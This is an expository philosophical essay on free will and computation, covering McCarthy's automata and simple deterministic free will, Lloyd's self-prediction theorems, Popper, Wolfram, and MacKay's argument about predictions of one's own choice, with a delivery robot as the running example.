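McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed that a program should learn from its mistakes in this way. It would work out what it could have done to succeed, then change its procedures so that they would have produced that action.

McCarthy (1996), in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, gave the example of a driver who overtakes safely near the top of a hill. She may realise that if another car had come over the hill just then, there would have been a head-on collision. Trial and error alone would teach her that overtaking there is safe. McCarthy argued that counterfactuals let a system learn from experiences it never had. A robot without them could still learn a lot, but it might need a real collision to learn that overtaking there is dangerous.

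### Cutting the output lines

To reason like this, a robot needs an exact meaning for "could have". McCarthy and Hayes represented the world as a system of connected automata, simple machines that each have a state and send signals to one another. At each step, an automaton's state and the signals it receives determine its next state. The whole system is deterministic if it has no inputs from outside.

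To find out what one automaton in a system can do, we disconnect its output lines and treat them as inputs we can set however we like. If some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually bring the system into a state that meets a condition, then the automaton can bring about that condition, even if it will never send those signals.

McCarthy (2000) worked through an example with three automata, under the motto "I can, but I won't", which he credited to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. All three automata start in state 0, and all states and signals are natural numbers. Automaton 1 sends the signal 2 when its state is 0 and the signal 1 otherwise, and its state rises by 1 at every step. Automaton 3 stays in state 0 and sends 0. Automaton 2 adds what it receives to its own state, counting the signal from automaton 3 twice:

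a2(t + 1) = a2(t) + s1(t) + 2·s3(t)

Here a2 is the state of automaton 2, s1 and s3 are the signals from automata 1 and 3, and t is the time. The question is whether automaton 2 can ever be in state 1.

| | Signal from automaton 1 at time 0 | Signal from automaton 3 at time 0 | State of automaton 2 at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing cut | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Automaton 1's line cut and set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
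| Automaton 3's line cut and set to any number x | 2 | x | 2 + 2x |

If we leave the system alone, automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2 and never comes down again, so it is never in state 1. Automaton 1 could have put it in state 1 by sending 1 instead of 2 at the start. So automaton 1 can, but it won't. Automaton 3 cannot, because automaton 1 has already sent a 2 and nothing that automaton 3 sends can lower the total. (McCarthy's explanation of this last result contains a slip. He wrote that automaton 1's signal puts automaton 2 in state 1, but by his own equations it is state 2.)

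McCarthy and Hayes thought this was roughly the right sense of "can" for a program that decides by reasoning. Such a program has not yet computed what it will do, so it should consider everything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

They saw that the definition needs more care when signals also arrive from outside. Suppose the delivery robot must go through one of two doors, and each morning a caretaker unlocks only one of them, but which one varies. No fixed series of wheel movements would get the robot through every morning, so it "can" get through only if the definition lets its movements depend on what its sensors detect, rather than requiring a fixed series that works whatever happens.

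### Where to make the cut

Oddly, the definition makes what an automaton can do depend on its position in the system and not on what is inside it. If someone replaced automaton 1 with a different machine on the same output line, the new machine could bring about the same things. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this seems wrong for people, and they moved the cut further inside to fix it.

If we cut at a man's joints and allow any series of joint movements, we can ask whether he could fit through a hole. But we also have to say that he can jump over a building, since some series of movements would carry him over it. If we cut instead where nerve signals reach his muscles, he can't jump over the building, because his muscles aren't strong enough. We would still have to say that he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned to, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

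To get closer to the everyday meaning, McCarthy and Hayes imagined an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the part of the brain that holds the man's knowledge. With the cut between these two parts, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. Narrowing the sense of "can" further and further would end with one in which he can do only what he actually does. They thought this last sense would be superfluous, and that people use several of the others, sometimes two in the same sentence.

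On Monday, when its battery was low, the delivery robot denied that it could have turned right. It was using "could" in a narrow sense, which covers only what it could do while obeying the rule about charging. In a wide sense it could have turned right, because its wheels could have carried it down the right corridor.

The answers also depend on how we divide the world into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Martian who treats all the heads in a room as one automaton and all the bodies as another, and so disagrees with us about who can do what. They replied that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads. They also sketched a counting argument that a system which divides neatly in one way will very rarely divide neatly in another, though they did not work out the numbers.

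### Simple deterministic free will

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, described a minimal two-stage process of choosing that he considered the most basic part of human free will. The first stage works out the available actions and their consequences, and the second selects the action with the most preferred consequences.

The listing stage uses a non-deterministic theory, meaning one that describes what would follow from each action but not which action will happen. A road map is similar, since it shows where each turn leads but not which turn the driver will take. McCarthy wrote Result(a, s) for the situation that follows if someone does action a in situation s. Two formulas then make the theory deterministic:

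Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s), s), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

In the upper formula, the actor does whatever Choose selects. In the lower one, Choose selects a1 if the actor prefers its result to that of a2, and a2 otherwise. The actor therefore selects a2 when it has no preference, so it would not starve between two equally good piles of hay.

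McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to have more money. Action A1 would leave him with two million dollars and action A2 with one million. It follows from the formulas that he does A1. The theory still includes the fact that A2 would have left him with one million. John needed that fact to choose, even though he was never going to do A2, because without it he would have had nothing to compare A1 with.

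The results an agent compares are what McCarthy called approximate situations, not complete states of the world. He considered designing them well part of the problem of building human-level AI. John might be wrong about what A2 was worth.

McCarthy used the two stages to explain the sensation of free will. He thought it arises because the listing stage uses a non-deterministic theory and because the agent can then introspect on the options it has identified. Someone who examines her own mind at that point finds several possible actions and their consequences, but nothing that yet determines which one she will take.

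McCarthy's account supplies the list of options that Minsky's lacked. Minsky explained the sense of freedom by what the chooser cannot observe, which fits well with McCarthy's explanation by what she can. In the choice-blindness experiments, for example, people knew they were choosing between two faces but often gave reasons for their choice that could not have been right.

McCarthy went further and wrote that an agent's report about its choices, whether spoken or only thought, constitutes the human sensation of free will. He gave no argument for this. Anyone who thinks a robot could report its options without feeling anything will object that he explained the report but not the sensation.

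### Why a table of moves is not enough

McCarthy thought that chess programs have simple deterministic free will because they compare the consequences of different moves. A noughts-and-crosses program may do the same, but the game has so few positions that a programmer could instead store the right move for each one in a table. A program that used the table would play identically but would have no free will in McCarthy's sense, because it would never compare moves. The programmer Ken Thompson had built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces.

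So whether a system has this kind of free will depends on its internal structure and not just on its behaviour. McCarthy conjectured that any program that plays full chess successfully must have it, because a lookup table for the whole game would be impossibly large. This assumes that a program must either look ahead or look up the answer, but a program might instead learn to score each move without working out where it leads. McCarthy considered a version of his formulas in which the agent directly prefers one action to another, but doubted it would be useful because he didn't see how to represent everyday preferences between actions except as preferences between their results.

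The definition excludes much human behaviour. McCarthy noted that people often practise a skill to replace comparing options with an automatic response. An experienced driver who brakes without thinking is not exercising free will in his sense, and neither were Libet's students when they waited for an urge to bend a finger. The delivery robot exercised it when it compared two corridors on Tuesday, but not when it followed the rule about charging on Monday. Many people would say that someone who keeps a promise without considering the alternative acts freely, so McCarthy's definition describes deliberation better than freedom in general.

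Because the definition is about structure, experiments can test for that structure. McCarthy proposed one in which an ape moves a lever to push a treat off a shelf to the left or right. The treat bounces off six baffles that the ape can see and ends up with either that ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought one could reasonably conclude that it was predicting the bounces. The ape might instead have found a shortcut that works for all 64.

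### Having options and knowing about them

A robot may have options that it doesn't know about. In the 2000 paper, McCarthy defined the set of things an agent P can achieve in situation s as

Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)}

In his view, this set usually depends only on the agent's position in the world, but the agent needs the right internal structure to know what is in the set. If the delivery robot's list of closed corridors is out of date, it may fail to consider a corridor that has since reopened.

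Someone can also know that she is able to do something without knowing how. In McCarthy's example, a newspaper reader knows she can force checkmate in three moves because the chess column says so, but she hasn't found the moves.

McCarthy thought the chess programs of his time had many options but knew little about them as a set. A typical program scored its moves one at a time and picked the one with the highest score. A human player also notices when a position is "cramped", meaning it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and will try to cramp an opponent for that reason alone. McCarthy guessed a program would need this sort of knowledge to match the chess computer Deep Blue with a millionth of the computation.

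Robots would benefit in a similar way. A robot that notices it has too few options can arrange to have more in a similar situation later, unlike one that only scores its current options. McCarthy therefore concluded that awareness of one's free will is useful in itself and not just a by-product of other abilities.

### How one agent can be freer than another

McCarthy also proposed a way to compare how free an agent is in different situations. He counted situation s1 as at least as free as s2 if the agent can achieve from s1 every condition it could achieve by a single action from s2. For example, the delivery robot can reach ten desks when a locked door keeps it on the ground floor. If the caretaker unlocks the door and the robot can reach those ten and five more, the new situation is freer.

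This definition does not concern determinism. McCarthy remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics or chaos theory.

The same comparison could apply to two agents, and McCarthy did think that some agents have more free will than others. But comparing sets of options often gives no answer. If one robot can reach desks 1 and 2 and another can reach desks 2 and 3, neither set contains the other, so neither robot is at least as free as the other. The same will usually be true of a person and a machine. A navigation program can compare thousands of routes in a second, but it cannot walk. If we restrict the comparison to one task, the result may be a tie, since a chess program and a person who play from the same position have the same legal moves. The program might then be better only at predicting where those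 moves lead.

More options are not always better for an agent. McCarthy mentioned people who burn their bridges or promise to love until death. They may fear their preferences will change, or gain something now by committing themselves. He found the conditions for this too difficult to formalise.

### Self-knowledge that people lack

McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, argued that a robot would need a lot of information about its own mind to do the jobs people would give it. He thought that some features of human consciousness would be unwanted, and that some useful forms of self-knowledge which people lack had already proved feasible in limited contexts.

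One clear advantage a machine could have over people is access to the details of its own processing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2009) pointed out in *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness* that someone who sets up a program correctly can have it report which line of code it is executing. Nobody can do the equivalent with a brain. McCarthy also wanted robots to keep track of where their beliefs came from and to be able to explain why they don't believe something. Such a record might have helped Nisbett and Wilson's students explain why they had named Tide.

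McCarthy also considered it important for a robot to know what it doesn't know. It will often have to conclude that its memory can't settle a question and that it must look elsewhere for the answer. He proposed to formalise this with an idea from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that if certain mathematical axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when one adds a further statement. For the delivery robot, this means roughly that if "the right corridor is empty" and "the right corridor is not empty" are each consistent with everything in its memory, it doesn't know which is true and should go and look.

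In his slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, McCarthy (2004) listed battery level and available memory among the easy things for a system to be aware of. He also included its purposes, its lack of knowledge, and the actions it is free to choose among. In the version of the 1995 paper that he revised until 2002, he wrote that programs with much introspective consciousness did not yet exist.

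### Is this "could have" strong enough?

By McCarthy's definition, the delivery robot was correct on Tuesday when it said that it could have turned right, because if we cut the lines to its wheels and send the signals for a right turn, it goes down the right corridor. Adding the planner's estimates to its self-model doesn't change this. The robot can then say that it could have turned right but didn't, because the left corridor was two seconds quicker. McCarthy's "could have" is compatible with a complete explanation of the choice, unlike Minsky's "will", which shrinks whenever someone discovers a cause.

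The robot might still be mistaken in an ordinary way, for example if the right corridor was locked. It might also make the missing-cause error. Because its listing stage leaves open which way it will turn, it might infer that nothing in the world determined which way it would turn. But it doesn't need that inference to choose well or learn from its choices.

An incompatibilist will object that McCarthy has made the belief true by weakening it. She thinks it leaves out a kind of choice that, according to van Inwagen's consequence argument, determinism rules out. The argument relies on the principle that if someone has no choice about certain facts, and no choice about whether those facts lead to an outcome, then she has no choice about the outcome. If determinism is true, the driver at the fork has no choice about the distant past and the laws of nature, or about whether they lead her to take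 the river road, so she has no choice about taking it.

McCarthy's three automata show where he and van Inwagen disagree. The starting states and the equations together imply that automaton 2 is never in state 1, and automaton 1 set neither the states nor the equations. McCarthy concludes that automaton 1 "can" put automaton 2 in state 1 only by cutting automaton 1's output line, which removes the equation for its signal. The incompatibilist can say that this equation is one of the laws of the automata's world, so McCarthy has described what would be possible under different laws. She can add that, by McCarthy's own account, "can" depends on an automaton's position, so the cut shows only that some machine in that position could do it, not that automaton 1 could.

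The philosopher David Lewis gave a compatibilist answer in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He distinguished the ability to break a law of nature from the ability to do something such that, if one did it, some law would have been broken. Nobody has the first ability, but Lewis thought that a free agent in a deterministic world can have the second. If the driver had taken the motorway, the actual laws would have failed shortly before her turn, but she doesn't need to be able to cause that failure. McCarthy's cut is similar because it leaves the past unchanged and suspends one equation at the moment of the output.

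Lewis's answer shows that a compatibilist can resist the argument, but it doesn't show that McCarthy's "can" is the right one. Suppose a man is so afraid of spiders that he cannot bring himself to touch one. If we cut at his nerves, some signals would move his hand to the spider, so he "can" touch it in McCarthy's sense, though most people would say he can't. McCarthy could move the cut further inside so that the fear counts as a limit. But he gave no rule for stopping there, and if we go on until everything that influences the man counts as a limit, he can do only what he actually does. McCarthy and Hayes considered this sense of "can" superfluous, and in a deterministic world it is close to the sense the incompatibilist cares about.

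McCarthy had good reason to avoid that sense when designing a robot, because a robot that used it could not compare options. But an incompatibilist can agree that robots should use McCarthy's "can" and still deny that having options in this sense is free will. McCarthy's claim that AI depends on a compatibilist view seems too strong, since a programmer who rejects compatibilism could build the same robot and describe it differently.

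The surveys by Nahmias and his colleagues suggest that many people mean something closer to McCarthy's sense when they say they could have done otherwise. If a robot meant the same thing, its belief would not be an illusion. The incompatibilist's stronger sense matters most to people who think blame requires it, and McCarthy deliberately left praise and blame out of his theory. He wrote that these require more structure than simple choice, and that he didn't know whether all praise or blame for robots would be artificial.

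## Lloyd's proof that a decision-maker cannot always predict itself

McCarthy's robot treats several actions as open because it has not yet computed which one it will take. The physicist Seth Lloyd thinks this kind of ignorance gives people the impression of being free, and that self-knowledge could never completely remove that ignorance. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argued that anything that decides by a systematic process, whether a person, a dog or a phone, will sometimes be unable to know its decision before making it. His proofs adapt Alan Turing's work on what computers cannot do.

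Lloyd leaves open whether free will is compatible with determinism. He says a compatibilist can regard the inability to foresee one's own decisions as a genuine feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can regard it as the source of the illusion that nothing determined the decision beforehand. This illusion is the missing-cause error. Like Minsky, Lloyd thinks chance gives no real freedom, so he doubts that quantum mechanics helps. His theorems apply whether or not the decision process involves chance.

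### Programs that may never stop

Minsky used the Turing machine to argue that a machine can contain a complete model of itself. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares and a short table of rules. At each step it reads one square, and the rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. It is very slow, but it can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. Lloyd assumes that a Turing machine could also simulate the laws of physics, so the driver's deliberation at the fork counts as a computation too. He doesn't claim that anyone could simulate a person in practice.

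Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches 100 will stop, and one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number won't. It may be hard to tell whether a long program will stop without running it, and a program that is still running after a week might stop a minute later. The halting problem is to find a single method for working out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

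Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a programmer had such a method. She could use it to write a new program that reads the text of any program and works out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The new program loops forever if the answer is that it would stop, and stops if the answer is that it would run forever. If she gives the new program its own text, it does the opposite of whatever answer the method produces, so the method doesn't work for every program.

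Lloyd applies this to "deciders", which receive a question and either answer yes or no or never reach an answer. A method that predicted every decider correctly would also identify those that never answer, which would solve the halting problem. So no method can work out, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision and what that decision will be. People can keep improving a method that is allowed to make mistakes, but it will always get some cases wrong or return "don't know".

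Lloyd acknowledges that this might not matter much in practice. The proof allows unlimited time and memory, and short programs rarely run for a very long time and then stop. The driver also can't deliberate forever, because she will reach the fork.

### A deadline for deciding

Lloyd's second result therefore gives each decider a limited number of steps, T, which depends on the length of its program and of the question. If it hasn't answered by then, its silence counts as a no. In his example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point must fight. Running the decider until the deadline now always predicts its decision, but this is no quicker than waiting for the decider itself, so Lloyd asks whether some general method could always find the answer within T steps.

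A computer stores every program and every question as a string of zeros and ones, which is also a number, so we can list the deciders and the questions in order. Suppose that the first four deciders answer the first four questions as follows:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
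| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Contrarian | no | yes | no | yes |

The last row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so the contrarian disagrees with decider 1 about question 1, decider 2 about question 2, and so on, however long the table is.

Now suppose a predictor can fill in any cell of the table before the deadline. Then the contrarian can be built as a real program. Given any number k, the program uses the predictor to find decider k's answer to question k, then gives the opposite answer. If we ignore the few extra steps this takes, the contrarian also meets the deadline, so it must be one of the deciders in the table. Say it is decider 57. Its answer to question 57 is the entry in row 57, column 57, but its program gives the opposite of that entry. This is a contradiction, so no predictor can fill in every cell before the deadline.

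A slower predictor avoids the contradiction, because a contrarian that relied on it would miss the deadline, which counts as answering no. The computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who developed this kind of argument in 1965, showed that the time needed to compute the contrarian's answers grows no faster than the square of T.

### Simulating oneself

Lloyd then considers a decider that answers questions about itself. Most computers are universal, meaning they can run any program if they have enough memory, including a simulation of another computer or of themselves. The same argument shows that a universal decider must sometimes fail to answer questions about its own future decisions, and that it can't always answer them within a time limit. Lloyd concludes that such a decider takes longer to simulate its decision-making than to go through it.

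This conclusion is too strong if applied to every decision. Suppose a program counts to a million and then answers yes, whatever the question. Anyone who has read the program can predict its answer immediately, and a programmer could add a line at the start that prints the prediction. The proof shows only that no single method can predict every decider's answer to every question before the deadline. Lloyd sometimes acknowledges this by adding "in general" or "sometimes", but he also writes that predicting our decisions takes at least as much effort "on average" as making them, and the diagonal argument proves nothing about averages.

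When the navigation program predicts its route by running its calculation twice, the prediction takes no longer than the decision. But Lloyd could reply that the program has just decided early. The same seems true of people, at least in some cases. If the driver predicts which road she will take by weighing the view against the traffic, it is hard to say how this differs from choosing the road.

The theorem also concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, so a faster computer could take more steps than the driver's brain and still finish first. Lloyd thinks it would be demoralising to have such a computer present you with a decision you were still struggling to make. But he points out that even if a neuroscientist correctly predicted a decision from someone's brain signals, the person would still not know what she would decide.

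### A test that a machine gives itself

Lloyd uses these results to propose a test of whether someone or something is likely to believe that it has free will. It consists of four questions that the decider asks itself:

1. Am I a decider? Here this means anything that takes in the information needed for a decision, processes it and issues the decision.
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
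3. Can I simulate my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. Lloyd says a decider that answers yes to all four is lying.

A thermostat makes decisions by comparing the temperature with a setting and turning the furnace on or off. Lloyd doubts that it regards itself as free, for two reasons. It has only two internal states, so a more capable system can predict it completely, and it is too simple to simulate itself or answer questions about the simulation. As the test is worded, the thermostat passes the first two questions, because a computer can easily simulate it, and fails the third. It couldn't predict its own decisions either, so even on Lloyd's account, a belief in free will requires some kind of self-model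 as well as the inability to predict oneself.

Lloyd thinks that a phone's or computer's operating system might pass his test for free will. It decides which programs run and when to interrupt them, it can simulate other computers if it has enough memory, and it has to keep track of itself because it also needs memory and processing time. Present operating systems don't answer questions about themselves, but Lloyd sees no reason why programmers couldn't make one that does. He invents a conversation in which an operating system says that it is in charge and that it can't know its decisions until it has run its algorithms, then crashes when the user asks whether it decides of its own free will.

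Passing the test doesn't require consciousness. An operating system needs only enough self-reference to allocate resources to itself in order to pass, which Lloyd calls "a far cry from full self-consciousness". So if he is right, the test is about belief in free will rather than the sense of choice.

An outsider would learn very little from the test because, as Lloyd admits, a trivial program could answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions. He says the test is for the decider's own benefit, so a decider that cheats deceives only itself. Researchers have instead checked language models' predictions against the models' actual choices, in experiments that a later section describes.

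### Lloyd's lunch

Lloyd doesn't specify which decisions his fourth question is about. In a passage reprinted from his earlier book, he describes going for lunch with his wife at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. For years he studied the menu at length and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, with posole instead of rice. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife always knew what he would order.

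Lloyd tells this story to show that other people can predict our choices when we can't. However, his theorems can't explain the difference, because they apply to his wife as much as to him. She presumably remembered his previous lunches rather than simulating his deliberation, and he could have remembered them too. So an impossible or lengthy calculation wasn't what kept Lloyd from foreseeing his order. Perhaps he was thinking about the menu instead of his habits.

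If he had thought about his habits, he could truthfully have answered yes to the fourth question, at least about lunch. The delivery robot could too, if its log showed that it had turned left on each of the last 200 mornings. Lloyd's theorems would support a no if he changed the question to "Can I predict all my decisions beforehand?" But it is hard to see why being unable to predict every decision should make this particular one seem free.

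The decision that the proof shows to be unpredictable is also an unusual one, made by a program that contains the predictor and was designed to contradict it. Other decisions, such as choosing lunch or a road home, may be equally hard to predict, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

Real machines are also finite. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states. If it is deterministic and receives no input, it must either stop within that many steps or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. A larger computer could in principle detect this, so the halting problem is solvable for any real machine. Lloyd avoids this difficulty by assuming that the machine can get more memory whenever it needs it. The time-limited result also requires an infinite list of deciders and questions. If the list were finite, someone could work out all the answers beforehand and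 store them in a table, and looking them up might be quicker than deciding.

These objections matter less in practice than in theory. A memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will check them all or store an answer for each. Real machines may well be unable to predict many of their decisions. If so, it is because those particular decisions are hard to compute, and Lloyd's theorems don't measure how hard a particular decision is.

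### Popper's predictor and Wolfram's cells

Lloyd credits the philosopher Karl Popper with an earlier, similar suggestion that free will is connected with the limits of self-prediction. In a two-part article in 1950, Popper attacked what he called scientific determinism, the doctrine that a predictor within the physical world could in principle calculate every event in advance to any desired precision. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, explains that Popper saw both a physical and a logical obstacle to a machine predicting itself. The logical obstacle came from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements.

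The difficulty extends to predicting other things. Popper argued that once a system obtains information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does. The two then form a single system, and the predictor has to predict itself. (Donald MacKay later asked what happens when a person learns of a prediction of her own choice, which the next section discusses.)

Popper concluded that even classical physics contains a kind of indeterminacy, which he thought necessary but not sufficient for free will. His conclusion about indeterminacy follows only if determinism means predictability from within the world, which is how Takács defines it. Determinism in the usual sense could be true even if no machine in the world could predict everything. For example, the contrarian program's rules determine every step it takes. Takács also concedes that the paradox of self-prediction adds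 little to our understanding of free will, partly because philosophers don't agree on what free will is.

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram explains the appearance of freedom by what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no essentially shorter way to find out what it will do than to go through its steps. Many processes have shortcuts. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) gives the example of a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can calculate from Kepler's laws without following its molecules.

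In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram discusses cellular automata, grids of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Even a simple rule can produce a pattern so complicated that Wolfram says one might say the automaton "just decides to do this or that". He suspects that the brain is also irreducible and that this is why the will appears free, but he doesn't prove it. The idea is closely related to the halting problem. Wolfram explains that asking how an automaton's pattern will end up after unlimited time leads to the undecidability that logicians discovered in the 1930s.

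Wolfram's explanation works best when someone is judging a system from the outside. He says that our main criterion for calling a system free is that we can't readily predict it, and that if we could, its behaviour would not be free. Lloyd's lunch order is a counterexample to the first claim, since his wife could predict it and presumably still thought he had chosen it. A compatibilist would also reject the second claim.

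The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free, and that Wolfram never hints that our decisions really are free. The first point seems correct, and it also applies to Lloyd's argument. But the second is not quite fair to Wolfram, who writes in his book that people who follow definite rules can still "in a meaningful way show free will".

### A distant digit of pi

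Nobody has computed the digits of pi beyond a certain point. Mathematics already determines what they are, but we can only find them by doing a long calculation. Still, nobody feels that one of these digits is free to be a 3 or a 7, or that they get to choose which it is. So not knowing an outcome that we have to compute can't fully explain the sense of choice or belief in free will.

We can make the digit of pi part of a decision, since Lloyd could answer that a digit alone is not a decision and that his account covers only deciders. Suppose the driver decides to take the river road if the digit is even and the motorway if it is odd, and her phone computes it just before she reaches the fork. She is a decider, she can simulate herself to some extent, and she can't predict which way she will go. She might feel that she freely adopted the rule, but probably not that it was up to her which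 road the rule selected. She is in the same position as someone who tosses a coin, and Lloyd himself says that the coin makes that decision.

A better reply uses the compatibilist's point that an ordinary choice depends on what the chooser wants, whereas the digit would have been the same whatever anyone wanted. On this view, a choice seems free only if the chooser sees several options as open and also takes the outcome to depend on her own reasons and wishes. Not knowing the outcome may help keep the options open in her mind, but it is probably not necessary, since someone who is certain that she will order tea can still feel that it is up to her.

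Krumm and Müller offer another reply, which concerns whether a choice is free, not just whether it seems free. They imagine a cook called John who one morning remembers his late Canadian wife and decides to make an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup for breakfast. The night before, scientists scanned John and his flat, and a computer locked in a safe used the scan to simulate him and correctly predict the omelette. Krumm and Müller argue that John is equally free whether the computer finished before or after breakfast. If they are right, Lloyd's results about how long predictions take are irrelevant to whether a choice is free.

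Instead, they think it matters whether the computer could have got the right answer without simulating something that corresponds to John's thoughts about his wife. If it could, John has reason to worry that those thoughts were irrelevant. If every successful simulation has to include them, the thoughts can reasonably count as the source of his choice, and the computer has just produced another version of John. The digit of pi is different because it can be calculated without simulating the thoughts of the person waiting for the result.

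Krumm and Müller conjecture that a universal machine can usually reproduce another program's results only by simulating it step by step, but they could not prove this or even state it precisely. They showed that it holds for the universal machines in standard textbooks. But one can build a universal machine that encrypts nearly all the data in its simulation, so that no simple procedure could find John's thoughts in it. If we allow more complicated procedures for reading the machine's memory, the procedure itself might do the simulating, and then even a machine that only counts time would qualify as a simulation of John.

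Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't distinguish free choices from other computations. A program that calculates pi might also be the source of its digits in this sense, if other machines could reproduce its output only by going through the same steps. Krumm and Müller can call John the source of his breakfast choice because they identify him with the thoughts and emotions that produced it. Similarly, the delivery robot would have to be identified with the process that compares the corridors, but its self-model leaves that process out.

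## A program that can read its own code and still has to choose

Suppose engineers give the delivery robot its own source code, all of its data and plenty of time to study them. Its self-model would then include the process that compares the corridors. Lloyd's proofs rule out a method that predicts every decision in advance, but the robot might still predict many of its turns, or someone else might predict them and tell it. We might expect such a robot to stop seeing itself as having a choice, because it would know which corridor it would take.

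### Hearing a prediction of your own choice

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay considered the human version of this in his 1960 paper *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), a talk summarising the argument, he imagined a super-scientist who knows everything about a man's brain and can calculate what it will do next. The scientist writes a description of the brain and shows it to the man.

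If the description is about the man's metabolism, reading it makes no difference. If it is about his breathing, the excitement of reading it may change the rate, but the scientist can allow for that by writing down a rate that will be correct once the man has read it. But believing the description changes the part of the brain that takes it in, so a description of that part as it was beforehand is now out of date. The scientist can't allow for this change in advance, because the brain would already have to be in the state that reading the description is supposed to produce. MacKay concluded that the man would be wrong to believe the description, although the scientist is right to believe it as long as he doesn't show it to the man.

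According to MacKay, the man would be right to believe that he has a decision to make, and that it won't be made unless he makes it. This requires a gap only in what he can correctly believe about the causes operating in his brain, not in the causes themselves.

In the discussion after the talk, a Major Hume asked about a scientist who lies. The scientist calculates that if he tells a man "you will choose porridge", the man will choose prunes out of contrariness. So he writes down "prunes" and says "porridge". MacKay replied that the scientist isn't telling the man anything the man ought to believe, and that the real prediction would no longer be valid if the scientist told him.

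MacKay's argument works best for a complete description of the brain, and a choice is much less detailed than that. If the driver at the fork will take the river road whether or not anyone tells her so, then "you will take the river road" stays true when she believes it, even though believing it changes her brain. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, similarly objects that a prediction could already include the effects of being told, though he admits that his confidence in solving such problems is a fallible intuition. He also recommends a 1971 reply by John Watkins, who attached an "other things being equal" clause to the predictions. The scientist then predicts, roughly, that the man will choose prunes if nobody interferes. That can be true for everyone, including the man, and telling him doesn't make it false, because it only means that the condition no longer holds.

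Fink thinks that what remains of MacKay's argument is ordinary ignorance. Someone who is deliberating doesn't yet know what she will decide, even if an observer does, and Fink considers this ignorance essential to free choice.

### A copy that decides first

An ordinary engineer can predict the delivery robot's choice by copying its software and data onto a faster computer and giving the copy the same sensor readings. The copy produces the answer "left" while the robot is still comparing corridors. The robot will turn left if she keeps this answer to herself. But if she sends it to the robot, the robot has an input that the copy never had, so the prediction may no longer hold.

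She could send the copy a message too, but she would have to pick the message before knowing the answer. Whether she can find one that comes true depends on how the robot responds to messages:

| How the robot responds | Told "left" | Told "right" | Messages that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the corridors and ignores the message | left | left | "left" |
| Does what the message predicts | left | right | both |
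| Does the opposite | right | left | neither |

Only the contrary robot fully supports MacKay's claim about choices. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes an equally simple device, a box that flashes red if someone predicts green and green if someone predicts red. Anyone can build one in a deterministic world. A faster predictor would still fail, because the box acts after it receives the prediction.

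Ismael also explains why determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone could predict the future perfectly. Only the whole past fixes the future, and nobody inside the world can establish that she has left nothing out. The engineer might know everything about the robot and the corridors and still be wrong because a trolley is coming up in the lift.

Whichever prediction the obedient robot believed, "left" or "right", would come true. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a predictor can control an agent like this by choosing which prediction to share. They add that the predictor has this power because of how the agent responds to predictions, so an agent that can choose how it responds can choose responses that benefit it.

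The robot that ignores messages can accept the prediction "left" without paradox. But the prediction is reliable because the robot goes on to compare the corridors. If it stopped comparing them once it read the message, it would become the obedient robot, and a prediction of "right" would also have come true. It could reasonably skip the comparison if it knew that the copy had already made it with the same data, much as a person can rely on a decision she made the night before.

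MacKay would not have applied his argument to the robot. When Hume asked him about computers, MacKay answered that one could program the logic of the situation, but a computer handles only tokens of beliefs, so the question of what is true for it doesn't arise. The table doesn't depend on whether he was right, since it shows only what the robot does after each message.

### Betting on oneself

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi went further than MacKay, arguing that someone deciding what to do has no use for predictions of her own choice, even uncertain ones. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) asks whether someone can treat an action as a live option and also assign a probability to doing it. On the weak version of the thesis, the probability just can't be zero or one, while on the strong version she should assign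 no probability at all.

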